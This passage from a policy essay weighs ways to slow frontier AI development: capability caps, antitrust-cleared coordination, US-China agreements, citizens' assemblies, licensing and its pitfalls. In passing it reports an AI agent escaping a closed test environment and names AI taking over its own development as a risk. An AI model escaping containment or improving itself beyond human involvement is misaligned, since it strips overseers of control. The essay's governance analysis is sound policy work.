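There is a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity alone could achieve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a permanent cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years' worth of progress would then take

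2 / 0.52 ≈ 3.8 years,

and the chance of a four-year agreement arriving in time would rise from 22% to 48%. The ends of the interval give 33% and 65%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies, which might improve their later training faster if it were the only kind they could expand.

The benefit also shrinks with every month before the cap starts. If the companies took a year to agree on a cap, only the second year of progress would be slower. The two years would become about 2.9 years, and the chance would be 36%.

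### Does pacing need the agreements it is meant to buy time for?

One company can slow down without anyone's permission. When an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI responded in September by temporarily halting the training and testing of its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". Such a pause makes one company's models safer, but it does little to delay the first dangerous model because rivals keep working.

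Several American companies could slow down together if the government helped. Competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids deals that limit competition. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since firms that are allowed to discuss how fast to release models could easily start discussing prices. But the companies may not need an exemption, because the Justice Department can tell firms in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan. In March 2020 it promised to answer within seven days for work on the pandemic. It could do the same for a published safety plan, with officials attending the companies' discussions.

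An American slowdown could last only as long as the American lead over China. After that, China would pass American companies, and no administration seems likely to accept that. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement and a way to verify compliance, but arranging those is the four-year project that the slowdown was supposed to allow time for.

Only global pacing depends on the agreement. National pacing could provide perhaps a year, which the two governments could use to negotiate a longer slowdown. They would have to start talks at the beginning of that year, because waiting to see how the national slowdown went would use up the lead without any progress on the treaty.

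It also matters who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. That seems right, because an evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it, but only the company or the government can stop the model.

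Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A law would add penalties for companies that don't comply, but it would take time to pass and bring into force.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. That might be fairer, but somebody would have to set up the assembly and persuade the companies to obey it. The UN is no quicker, since its new AI panel and dialogue come up for review only in 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

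### Calls for a halt

Some campaigners think slowing down isn't enough. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest models. His *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) asks every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, particularly AI that improves itself. Countries would shut out companies that couldn't meet basic safety requirements.

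A country can close its market without a treaty. If the European Union refused to admit a model until its developer stopped using AI to design the next one, the developer would have to choose between selling in Europe and doing faster research. A small country would have much less influence, and no country could use its market to stop a company that used its best model only internally.

Amodei says halting all AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He and Aguirre are closer on AI self-improvement than they sound. Aguirre wants to stop it, while Amodei wants a legal limit that would keep it from running without human involvement.

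They disagree more about the past. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. He may be right about the research, but governments could have used the time. Even on the SAFE Act's 25-month timetable, a law legislators outlined in March 2023 would have applied from April 2025, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

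### The costs of haste

One argument against hurrying is that the companies that get licences could turn the system to their advantage. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, draws on the three million licences that the commission oversees for radio, television and phone signals. Officials originally intended broadcasting licences to promote competition and fairness as well as prevent interference. Over time, the industry got many of the duties attached to its licences weakened or removed, but kept the protection from competitors. He expects large AI companies to do the same.

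The comparison with radio is weaker than it looks. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so a licence for one shuts out the other, but an AI regulator could license every developer that passed its tests. The cost of the tests would still favour large companies. A public laboratory that tested small developers' models for free would help if the government set it up before the licensing requirement began.

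Brookings also warns of "pirate AI". The commission once traced an illegal radio station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and anyone can download and alter an open model just as easily. This is a good argument against relying on licences to control models that are already public, but a weaker one against licensing the next frontier model. Nobody can train a frontier model with home equipment, and a regulator could examine it before its developer released it for download.

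The article would keep the standards and the new agency from Altman's 2023 proposal but drop the licence. Dropping the licence wouldn't save much time, because a government would still have to write the standards and staff the agency.

A harder problem is that regulators might not know what to test. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) license medicines, and find that frontier AI meets few of them so far. A drug is one molecule that stays the same after approval, but customers and other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is hard to say when the result is a new product. A model that fails its review can still do harm if someone steals a copy and runs it, whereas a failed drug is harmless on the shelf. Drug reviewers also know roughly which harms to look for, but nobody has a full list of what could go wrong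 with AI or knows how likely each harm is.

Officials under pressure would probably test only for the dangers they had already thought of. Banks made this mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A licence based on such tests could be worse than none if it convinced people that a dangerous model was safe.

A regulator in a hurry might also approve a model if its developer promises to run more tests later. The FDA has tried this with drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI developer would have even less reason to finish its tests, because it would have replaced the model well before five years had passed.

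Staff numbers also limit what a quick law can do. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, compared with the 36 model evaluators at the EU's AI Office.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an "FDA for AI", but they expect governments to learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, much as American drug law grew from the weak Act of 1906. Governments that start with weak rules can tighten them later. European countries long had laxer drug licensing than the United States and then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think Europe is the stricter of the two.

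That process took most of a century, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually has a serious flaw when the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

Rules written in a hurry also go out of date, as the first chip controls did within months. This matters less if officials can change the rules easily. When biologists found that recombinant DNA was less dangerous than they had feared, NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, two and a half years after issuing them, without asking Congress. But only Congress could remove the default approval in the 1938 drug law, and it took more than two decades to do so. An AI licensing law could require permission in the statute itself and leave the thresholds and tests to a regulator that has to review them every six months.
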